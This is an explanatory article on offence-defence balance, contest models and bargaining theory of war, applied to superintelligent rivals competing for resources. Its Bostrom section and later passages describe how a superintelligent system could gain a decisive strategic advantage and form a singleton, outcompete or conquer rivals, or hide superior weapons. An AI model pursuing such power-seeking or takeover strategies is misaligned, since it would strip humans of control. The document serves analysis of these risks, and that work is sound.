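# Offence-defence balance and winner-take-all dynamics when superintelligent systems compete for resources

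## What do "offence-defence balance" and "winner-take-all" mean?

The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to take or destroy something with the resources a defender needs to prevent it. Political scientists developed the concept to explain why conquest and war are more common in some periods than in others. Winner-take-all dynamics are processes in which a modest early lead grows until one actor holds nearly everything at stake. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use both ideas to ask what would happen if several states, companies or AI systems had superintelligence and competed for the same land, energy, minerals or computing power. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

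Nobody has observed superintelligent systems competing for resources, so most of the theory comes from the study of states. States are a reasonable place to start because no higher authority enforces agreements between them, and the same might be true of superintelligent rivals. But a superintelligent system could perhaps copy itself or redesign its forces overnight, which no state can do, so the theory's definitions are safer to apply to these systems than its historical lessons.

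### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) says that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and that defence has the advantage when it is easier to protect and hold than to advance.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, wanted this definition to explain the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if no state wants a war. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them. German leaders knew that in any quarrel Britain could take their colonies and merchant ships hostage.

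The severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, about which Jervis asks two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Jervis makes the argument in words, and the figures here are invented to illustrate it. If fifty cents is enough and one side spends an extra 100 on arms, the other restores its safety with 50, the first responds with 25, and the total increase levels off at 200. If offsetting a dollar takes a dollar and a half, the responses grow to 150, 225 and 338, and keep growing until one side runs out of money.

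His other question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack or to wait. This matters more in a crisis than in an arms race. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) gives the example of a surprise strike that turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. The strike achieves little if an attacker needs three to one to conquer, but it may decide the war if 1.5 to one is enough, and both sides can work this out beforehand.

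Jervis's second variable is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. When they can, a state can make itself safe without frightening its neighbours by buying protection that is useless for attack. Fortifications are close to purely defensive because they cannot occupy foreign soil. So is Russia's broad railway gauge, which made it harder to supply an army invading Russia, though also a Russian army invading its neighbours. Most cases are less clear. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they look purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to arrive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. Jervis thinks some diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars went too far when they concluded that the distinction was hopeless. Weapons that cannot move are nearly always defensive, while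 those that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive.

Crossing the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe at the same time |
| Offensive and defensive arms differ | No dilemma, but aggression can pay; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

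Jervis places most of history in the top right. Europe before 1914 is an odd case because its leaders believed that offence had a large advantage, and they raced to arm and then to mobilise, much as states would in the doubly dangerous world. Jervis judges that their existing technology, especially machine guns and trenches, would have put them in the doubly stable world if they had understood it. Van Evera argues more generally that a false belief that conquest is easy brings the same dangers as easy conquest itself. He tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and found that beliefs about the balance had larger effects than the balance itself. Three case studies are weak evidence for a general law, but the 1914 example is hard to explain any other way.

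The doubly stable world may also be less reassuring than its name suggests. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state buys defensive arms, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. Jervis had partly conceded this point, noting that Hitler also built a line of forts. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to prove that it is peaceful. Montgomery argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive arms can be told apart and neither offence nor defence has the advantage.

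### Can anyone measure the balance?

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) quantify Jervis's "easier" as a ratio of costs. The balance is the amount the attacker must spend on forces able to capture the territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on forces to hold it. If the defender has spent 100 and the attacker would need to spend 300, the balance is 3. Higher numbers favour the defence.

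Predicting who wins requires both this ratio and the relative wealth of the two sides. A balance of 3 protects a state from a rival with twice its military budget, but not from one with four times its budget. Economists combine the two factors in a contest success function, a formula that converts the resources each side commits into its chance of winning.

Van Evera's definition is broader. He measures the overall balance by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a state with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. This depends on weapons, but also on oceans and mountains, alliances, and whether the population would fight on as guerrillas. Alliances matter because they can force an attacker to fight several armies, which makes conquest harder regardless of the weapons available.

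Van Evera also uses "offence-dominant" in a weak sense, to mean only that conquest is easier than usual, because he thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending. A claim that a new technology "favours the attacker" can therefore mean that attack now costs less than defence, or only that attack costs less than it used to. People sometimes disagree about AI and security because they mean different things by such claims. The cost ratio is the more useful definition for superintelligent rivals because it applies not only to territory but also to factories, data centres and anything else worth taking.

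Critics object that nobody can measure the balance, however carefully it is defined. European leaders, for example, misjudged it before 1914 and again before 1940. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to the defence. Later analyses cast doubt on this, and Jervis, writing five years after the war, declined to say whether they had.

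A related objection is that the balance depends on skill more than on technology. In 1940 German tanks led the breakthrough in the Ardennes that resulted in France's defeat. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quotes, thought that a properly concentrated French armoured reserve could have turned the same thrust into a disaster for Germany. If tanks can favour either attack or defence depending on who commands them, then "the balance of tank warfare" may measure little more than the skill of the commanders.

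Glaser and Kaufmann reply to each objection. They define the balance on the assumption that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so France's poor handling of its armour counts as a difference in skill and doesn't change the balance. They also argue that estimating the ratio requires only the campaign analysis that defence planners already do to judge whether an army could hold a given front.

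This seems right for familiar weapons, and it answers the objection that the concept is empty. It helps much less with new weapons. An analyst can study decades of tank battles to learn the best use of a tank, but nobody knows the best use of a weapon that a superintelligence has yet to design. Assuming competent use therefore gives an analyst very little idea of what the ratio would be for such a weapon.

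### Destroying, seizing, striking first and deterring

Writers who say that "offence has the advantage" may mean that an actor can destroy what a rival owns, that it can seize the rival's property in working order and use it, that it does better by striking first than by waiting, or that it can deter attacks by threatening to punish them. An actor often has some of these advantages without the others, as with nuclear weapons.

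Nuclear weapons make destruction easy, and Jervis reports general agreement that no defence can protect a population from them. They also make it very hard to conquer a country that has them, because the invader risks losing its own cities. Two scholars who agree on these facts can therefore describe them very differently. Van Evera uses "offence" to mean taking and holding territory, so he says thermonuclear weapons give the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis calls the situation a triumph of deterrence, though he adds that its effects are equivalent to those of a strong defence. Security also became fairly cheap. Jervis wrote in 1978 that deterring a direct attack on the United States took less than one per cent of national product.

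Whether striking first gives an advantage is a separate question. The answer depends on how each side deploys its weapons, even if they can destroy cities equally well. If two countries keep single-warhead missiles in hardened silos, an attacker needs more than one missile to destroy each enemy missile, so it would deplete its own arsenal faster than its rival's. Putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile reverses this, because one missile can then threaten several silos. Putting the missiles on submarines removes the incentive to strike first again, because the missiles are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines.

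The submarines provide second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a first attack. Where peace depends on this capability, an ordinarily defensive measure such as a shield over a country's cities becomes threatening, because the country could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis makes the same point about technology for hunting submarines, which is one reason strategists now worry about AI that might locate them.

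The difference between seizing and destroying matters in a contest over resources, because destroying may be far easier. An actor that wants to use its rival's power stations has to capture them intact, while one that only wants to cut off its rival's electricity can destroy them.

### Superintelligence, decisive advantage and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) established most of the vocabulary that writers on AI use for these outcomes. Bostrom starts with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way.

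He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. The definition covers one system or many, with any goals. A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Merely having the strongest army in the world falls well short of that.

An actor with such an advantage is in a position to form what *Superintelligence* terms a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency might be a machine, a government or a body that all the major powers have agreed to obey, and its rule might be kind or cruel. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent actors hold comparable power. (Scholars of international relations usually reserve "multipolar" for three or more great powers and call two "bipolar".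 In the AI literature two are enough.)

A state can have a decisive advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it proposed international control of atomic energy instead of attacking the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how the plan collapsed once Stalin saw that Western votes would outnumber his. It is doubtful, though, that America's lead was decisive in Bostrom's sense. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge stretch of territory and much of its army.

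According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom worries that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. Most people, for example, will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A machine could be indifferent to that kind of risk, or it could be more cautious than any human government. The argument is about what is possible for a designed mind and includes no estimate of how likely a reckless one would be.

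A multipolar world need not be permanent either. *Superintelligence* describes two ways a singleton could still emerge after several superintelligent systems exist. A second technological leap might give one of them the decisive advantage that none gained from the first. Or the powers might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and to divide the resources of space peacefully.

### Why the balance does not settle who wins

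Power will not necessarily stay divided if defence is strong, or end up entirely with one party if offence is strong.

Suppose that two actors start with 55 and 45 per cent of the world's resources, and that neither can profitably attack the other. If both grow at the same rate, their shares never change. If the larger actor grows by 10 per cent a year and the smaller by 5, the larger holds about 93 per cent after fifty years and more than 99 per cent after a hundred, without any fighting. The outcome here depends on whether having more resources lets an actor grow faster, which we cannot infer from facts about weapons.

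Growth of this kind can also eventually overcome the defender's advantage. If the cost ratio is 3, which strongly favours the defender, and both actors put the same share of their resources into arms, the leader can conquer its rival after about twenty years. So a defence-dominant world can produce one winner, either because the others become negligible or because the leader gains enough resources to conquer them.

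When strong offence makes resources easy to seize, it pushes towards a single winner. Van Evera explains that resources become more cumulative, meaning that each small conquest helps provide the resources for a larger one, and small gains can open the way to hegemony. He also notes an opposing force, since states hurry to help an aggressor's victims when they expect to be next, but he thinks the pressures towards conquest outweigh it.

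When destruction is easy but seizing resources is hard, there may be no winner. Two actors who can each ruin the other, and who cannot prevent retaliation, have nothing to gain from a war. They may deter each other for a long time, or deterrence may fail and both may lose most of what they were competing for. One actor can win only if a first strike reliably removes the other's ability to retaliate, and it then gets only what the strike left intact.

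## When does a contest over resources end with one winner?

When rivals fight over resources again and again, a small lead may grow or shrink, depending on how much each fight rewards the larger side. Economists describe this with a contest success function, most often

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

Here A and D are the resources the two sides commit, and p is the first side's chance of winning, or its share if they divide the prize. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest.

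The odds equal (A/D)^m, so a higher m favours the side that commits more. Suppose one side commits 60 and the other 40. The larger side's chance of winning is 55 per cent if m is 0.5, 60 per cent if m is 1, 69 per cent if m is 2, and 88 per cent if m is 5. A raffle has an m of 1, because someone who buys 60 per cent of the tickets has a 60 per cent chance of winning. In an auction where everybody pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the item, m is infinite.

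### A lead of 60 to 40

Suppose two actors start with 60 and 40 units, commit everything they have, and divide the next round's 100 units according to the result. The leader's percentage share then develops as follows:

| | m = 2 | m = 1 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After round 1 | 69.2 | 60 | 55.1 |
| After round 2 | 83.5 | 60 | 52.5 |
| After round 3 | 96.2 | 60 | 51.3 |
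| After round 4 | 99.8 | 60 | 50.6 |

Each round raises the odds to the power m. With m = 2, odds of 1.5:1 grow to 2.25:1, 5.06:1, 25.6:1 and then 657:1 after four rounds. With m = 0.5, each round takes the square root of the odds, which brings them closer to even.

If m is above 1, the leader eventually gets nearly everything, and the size of its lead affects only how long this takes. With m = 2, a lead of 51 to 49 takes seven rounds to pass 99 per cent, while a lead of 60 to 40 takes four. With m = 1.1, the 60:40 lead takes 26 rounds, which leaves much more time for something else to change the outcome.

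The example assumes that losing a round costs an actor part of its resources. If the winner of the first round takes everything, the contest ends immediately with one winner, whatever m is. A low m then only makes the winner harder to predict.

In the example, defending also gives neither side an advantage. Suppose instead that the cost ratio from the previous section is 3, so that each unit of defence counts as three. If the leader attacks with 60, the follower's 40 counts as 120, and the attack has a 20 per cent chance of success with m = 2 and about a one in a thousand chance with m = 10. But if the leader has four times the follower's resources, its chance is 64 per cent with m = 2 and 95 per cent with m = 10. Higher decisiveness therefore protects the follower while the leader's resource advantage is smaller than the defender's cost advantage, but favours the leader once it is larger.

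### Producing and fighting

Few actors can put everything into fighting, because they also have to produce what they live on. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled the choice between fighting and producing in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). He uses "anarchy" to mean competition without an authority that enforces ownership. His examples include Chicago's Prohibition gangs, gold miners facing claim jumpers, male elephant seals fighting over females, and rival states. He argues that such situations can be orderly, with each party holding and guarding its own resources. He excludes cases where nobody can hold the resource, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

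In the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines each side's share of the total. Divided power lasts only if the decisiveness of fighting, m, is below 1 and both sides' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive.

The reason is that a side's fighting strength depends on how much it holds and the fraction of that it devotes to fighting, while how much it holds depends in turn on its fighting strength. If the two sides devote fractions f₁ and f₂, the ratio of their resources settles at (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m)). With m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so a side that devotes a 10 per cent larger fraction than its rival ends up with about 52 per cent of the resources. With m = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the same difference gives it about 70 per cent. At m = 1 there is no longer a stable division.

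This gives both sides a reason to fight harder as m rises. In the simplest version, two equal rivals have 100 units of resources between them, and each devotes a fraction m/(2−m) of its share to fighting. With m = 0.5, each spends a third on fighting and has an income of 33. With m = 0.9, each spends 82 per cent and has an income of 9. If each side needs an income of 15 to survive, the arrangement fails once m passes about 0.82, well before it reaches 1. For an AI system, the minimum might be the electricity and replacement hardware it needs to keep running.

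Hirshleifer treats each side as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, treats each side as a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others, and gets the opposite result. Divided power is stable in this model even when the decisiveness parameter m is above 1, though it becomes easier to upset as decisiveness and the cost of fighting rise. Shirking may be one reason states survive even though wars are often decisive. Thousands of copies of one AI system with the same goal might not shirk, in which case Hirshleifer's model would describe them better than it describes states.

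### Why numbers can count twice

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a physical reason why decisiveness could be high. If every unit can see and shoot any enemy unit, each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. When 60 units fight 40 equal ones, the smaller force loses units 1.5 times as fast. Because it also has fewer units to lose, it loses 2.25 times as large a share of its strength as the larger force does, which is the square of 1.5, as in a contest with m = 2.

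Under Lanchester's square law, the quantity aA² − dD² stays constant throughout a battle, where a and d are the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemies. If 60 units fight 40 equal ones, the difference is 3,600 − 1,600 = 2,000, so about 45 of the larger force (the square root of 2,000) remain when the smaller is gone. The larger side loses about 15 units and destroys 40. Because the law squares numbers but not quality, a side with twice as many units can match an enemy whose units are up to four times as effective. The equations also leave out chance, so the stronger side always wins a fight to the finish, which corresponds to an m far higher than 2.

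The law fails when units cannot all aim at each other. Artillery that shells an area without seeing its targets hits more of them if the area is crowded, which removes part of the advantage of numbers. Losses then follow a linear law, under which 60 units against 40 leave only 20 survivors and twice the numbers offset only twice the quality. Concealment has a similar effect, because a small hidden force is hard to find. In a mountain pass where only ten units can fight at a time, the rest of the larger army has to wait.

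These conclusions are deduced from assumptions about which units can fire on which. They suggest that decisiveness (m) would be high between drone swarms that share sensor data and lower between rivals whose forces are hidden or scattered, but they don't give a value of m for either case.

### How much depends on the formula?

In 1989 Jack Hirshleifer compared the usual contest function, which depends on the ratio of the two sides' forces, with one that economists had neglected, which depends on the difference between them. The choice matters when both sides grow. With the ratio formula, 600 against 400 gives the same odds as 60 against 40. With a difference formula in which a lead of 20 gives odds of 1.5 to one, a lead of 200 gives odds of 58 to one. Contests between two rivals could then become much more decisive even if both grew at the same rate.

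With the ratio formula, an actor that commits nothing loses everything to a rival that commits anything, so neither can safely disarm or submit. With the difference formula, an unarmed actor keeps some chance of winning, and peace or submission may be its best choice. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula was closer to military experience.

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both formulas from more basic assumptions. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) describes four ways of deriving such functions and finds that all four can lead to the ratio formula. So the ratio formula isn't arbitrary, but the derivations leave the value of m open, and nobody can estimate it from contests that have never happened. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) avoids choosing a formula and writes the attacker's expected success as F(A, D),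 any function of the two investments, because the same ratio of forces may have different results in a small war and a large one.

### Coalitions against the leader

With three or more actors, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest. Suppose three actors hold 46, 27 and 27 units and fight under Lanchester's square law. If the leader fights the other two one after the other, it defeats both and has about 26 units left. If they fight it together, they have 54 units against 46 and win with about 28 left. A coalition therefore needs to act jointly, and before the leader holds more than half of all units, because after that the others combined cannot outnumber it.

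A coalition also has to hold together without anyone to enforce it. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook model a group of states that each want as much as possible of one divisible resource, which they can also use to defeat each other. They find at least one world in which every state keeps its sovereignty without outside enforcement. States there protect weak neighbours for the selfish reason Van Evera gave, that they themselves might be next. Niou and Ordeshook call this world abstract, and their result shows only that such stability is possible.

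Having more actors doesn't necessarily prevent power from concentrating. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families that inherit power, invest in gaining more, and compete in every generation for a fixed amount of resources. Power ends up shared equally among all families, shared equally among a few, or held by one. Competition can keep power evenly spread in small societies, but in sufficiently large ones power always ends up with a few families.

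The cause is what economists call the discouragement effect. This model uses a difference formula, which makes extra power worth most to closely matched families. A family that falls behind gains less from investing, so it invests less and falls further behind. Papazyan cites a review of experiments that found the same effect in people. But the families in the model care only about the present generation, and Papazyan notes that the results change if the players are very patient. Superintelligent systems might well be very patient, so it is unclear how far the model applies to a world with many of them.

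### Why rivals might settle instead

The examples so far assume that actors fight whenever they can, and that fighting takes effort but destroys nothing. Real wars destroy some of the resources being fought over. If each round of the 60:40 contest with m = 2 destroys 20 per cent of the resources, after four rounds the leader has defeated its rival but holds 99.8 per cent of only 41 units, less than the 60 it started with. The leader benefits from fighting only if each round destroys less than about 12 per cent, or if it cares more about its rival's weakness than about its own wealth.

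The political scientist James Fearon thinks theories of war have to explain why states fight even though war is wasteful. In the main example in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), two states bargain over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. In general, if the first state would win with probability p and war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer to war any deal that gives the first state between p − c₁ and p + c₂ of the prize.

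For the 60:40 rivals with m = 2, the leader would win a single decisive war with probability 69 per cent. If each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize in the war, fighting would leave the leader with 59 units on average. It already has 60, so it has no reason to fight or even to demand more. With m = 5, fighting would leave it with 78 on average, and the follower would have to give up at least 18 units to keep the peace.

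Fearon assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, which might not be true of a machine. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that because fighting destroys resources, even risk-seeking sides could find a deal they both prefer to war. For example, they could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, and save what the war would have destroyed. They could also use a lottery to allocate a prize that they cannot divide.

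Rivals who settle without fighting may still spend heavily on weapons, because each side's forces determine what it could gain by fighting and so what it can demand in a settlement. Skaperdas (2006) makes this point about both arms and spending on lawsuits.

Peace doesn't guarantee that power stays divided either. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small gain in territory makes only a small difference to military strength, the states never fight. Instead, a dissatisfied state demands a little more each round, just small enough an increase that its rival prefers to give in. The rival may lose most of its territory this way without a war.

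### Why settlements fail

Rivals may fail to reach a deal because each hides its strength. If both states in Fearon's $100 example are certain of victory, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Two rational states with the same information should agree on the odds, so Fearon concludes that each must know something the other does not.

In 1904 Japan knew much more than Russia about the quality of its own army, and its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the Far East. Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An actor with a secret weapon designed by a superintelligence could face the same choice between frightening its rival into a deal and keeping the weapon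 effective.

Powell thinks that theorists have relied too much on hidden information to explain war. Hidden information explains very long wars poorly, because each side knows the other well after a few years of fighting, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. It also doesn't explain why Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of Hitler's aims. Powell argues that in such cases a state has learned that it would rather fight its opponent than accommodate it.

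Rivals may instead fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal after the balance of power changes. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, and a declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it fights today. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent of the prize. If the state waits, its rival's chance of winning rises from 40 to 70 per cent. The rival can then demand 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, which leaves the state only 44 per cent. The rival can offer generous terms today, but a patient state cares much more about the years afterwards, so it attacks. If the rival's chance rose only to 60 per cent, waiting would leave the declining state with 52 per cent, and it would keep the peace.

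Under Powell's general condition, patient rivals fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If d is 20 per cent, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. The rivals in this model agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state doesn't need to fear an attack. As Fearon points out, it fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept.

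The effect of a shift in resources also depends on decisiveness, m. If a state's share of resources falls from 50 to 40 per cent, its rival's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points with m = 1, by 19 with m = 2 and by 38 with m = 5. With a fifth of the prize at risk, expecting this shift is enough to cause a war once m exceeds about 2.7. High decisiveness can therefore make a settlement impossible, as well as let a winner take everything.

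A first-strike advantage causes similar trouble, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but cannot safely turn their backs on each other. In Powell's version, with a fifth of the prize at risk, no peaceful division is safe if striking first rather than second changes a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. He thinks such advantages more often leave less room for a deal that is already difficult for other reasons.

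A concession can itself also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Powell finds that a single transfer makes war certain only if it changes the odds of winning a great deal, again by more than 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize. Few mountain passes would change the odds that much, but a chip factory or an AI system's trained parameters might, if the recipient could use them to build much better weapons.

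*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because the leading state could not credibly promise restraint. This follows from the models if the shift in power is as large and fast as the essay predicts and rivals can still stop the project by force. Both conditions are open questions. A rival that doesn't believe in superintelligence would see no reason to attack, and one that recognised it too late could not succeed.

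Fearon notes that a rising state may also want to transfer part of its gains to a rival to avoid an attack. European powers did this and called it compensation. They expected a state that gained territory to let the others gain some too. This works only if the state can hand over whatever makes it powerful and cannot quickly rebuild it.

Even when the balance of power isn't shifting, states may fight if deterring each other forever would take more resources than trying to remove the threat, as Powell points out. In the simple version of Hirshleifer's model with m = 0.5, armed peace leaves each side an income of 33 out of 100. Suppose they could instead fight one final war that destroyed 20 per cent of everything and left the winner with no rivals and no need for weapons. Each side would have an even chance of an income of 80, which is worth 40 on average, so two patient actors that didn't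 mind the risk would both prefer war to armed peace. They would do better still to disarm and take 50 each, but neither could trust the other to stay disarmed.

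## If both sides get smarter, does the attacker or the defender gain?

The examples so far have used a fixed cost ratio, usually 3, however much the two sides spent. If superintelligence multiplied every rival's forces by ten, that ratio might change. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled two quite different kinds of conflict, ground invasions and the search for software flaws. In each, as both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

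### A balance that depends on spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from F(A, D), the attacker's expected success. Success can be measured by territory captured, economic value taken, or whether the attacker wins.

The first measure, the ratio-for-success, is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. It is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, so higher numbers favour the attacker. The second measure, success-from-a-ratio, is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments. If both sides invest equally, it is F(D, D).

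Either measure can rise or fall as D grows. An older definition by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones obscured this possibility. It implies that if $3 million of offence is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

A wall shows why that may be false. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an invader can walk around it, but doubling its length closes the border. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, apparently in large part because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

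### Ten places to cross a border

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. It needs B times as many soldiers as the defender has at a point to break through there, and no more than M soldiers can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D soldiers evenly. The attacker sends M soldiers to as many points as it can. If it fills k points this way, k(M − BD/N) soldiers get through, or none if that number is negative.

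Suppose there are ten points with room for 1,000 soldiers each, and the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one:

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The defender has the same local advantage in every row. With small armies this hardly matters, because the attacker can find a point where it outnumbers the defenders ten to one. With 5,000 soldiers the defender can stop the largest force that fits at any point. An attacker with 10,000 would still fail, because the extra soldiers would have nowhere to fight.

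This last result depends on the limit M. The model also assumes that all points are alike, that no reinforcements arrive, and that losses follow a linear law. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions in turn and find that the pattern still holds. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues (1991), with several dozen parameters, also produces it.

The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the mechanism. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to guard many beaches thinly. Even so, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, and their troops were already crowding one of the beaches. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany might have held every plausible landing site. This is a guess about a hypothetical battle, so it doesn't test the model.

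### Twenty hidden flaws

A zero-day is a flaw in software that its developers and users don't know about. An attacker gains one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model there are N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one until none remain. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect A(N − D)/N zero-days. With ten flaws and equal efforts, the expected number rises from 0.9 at an effort of 1 to 2.5 at an effort of 5, then falls to zero at 10.

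The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. The example below, which uses invented numbers, drops the last assumption.

A program has 20 flaws, and a side that makes an effort of x finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x). The attacker alone knows about a flaw if it finds it and the defender doesn't, so with equal efforts the expected number is

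20(1 − e^(−x))e^(−x)

At x = 0.1, each side finds about a tenth of the flaws, and the attacker finds about 1.7 that the defender misses. That number peaks at 5 when x = 0.69 and each side finds half the flaws. At x = 3, each side finds 95 per cent, and the number falls to 0.9.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people have already searched for flaws. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by finding flaws, because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. His argument holds at x = 0.1, where the defender removes less than a tenth of what the attacker finds, but not at x = 3.

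Timothée Chauvin (2026) argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits: where are we headed?* that AI is moving software from sparse searches to dense ones. His best guess is that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it examined. If so, those programs are past the point where the attacker gains most. But he says it is also reasonable to expect each new model to uncover subtler flaws, in which case nobody knows how many remain.

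The assumption that the two sides search for flaws independently is also doubtful, though dropping it may help the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would know of none that the defender had missed. Chauvin expects two sides using the same AI model to find many of the same flaws. Attackers can partly avoid this overlap by searching where defenders haven't looked.

### When the defender cannot cover everything

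In both the border and software examples, enough defence at any one point stops an attack there, and enough investment covers every point. Until then, the attacker can exploit the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that offensive-then-defensive scaling follows whenever these conditions hold and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. The hardest condition to meet is defensive saturation, their term for the defender being able to cover every point.

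Missile defence probably doesn't meet it. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. On average, two missiles hit the ship if ten are fired, and twenty hit if a hundred are fired. The expected number of hits is QA(1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Multiplying both A and D by ten therefore multiplies the expected hits by ten.

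The defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this, and the interceptors would start to get in each other's way long before they were that dense. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate their movements and destroy several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation plausible for drone swarms but far from certain.

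It is therefore unsafe to assume that defence eventually wins elsewhere just because it does in the software model. A superintelligent defender might fix every flaw in a program and still be unable to deploy enough interceptors to protect a city.

### Slow repairs and new code

The 20-flaw example assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they instead repair only half of those flaws before an attacker can use them, the attacker has about 1.8 usable flaws at x = 0.1, 7.5 at x = 0.69 and 10 at x = 3. The number keeps rising as x grows, so the advantage never shifts towards the defender. In this example, that shift happens only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find.

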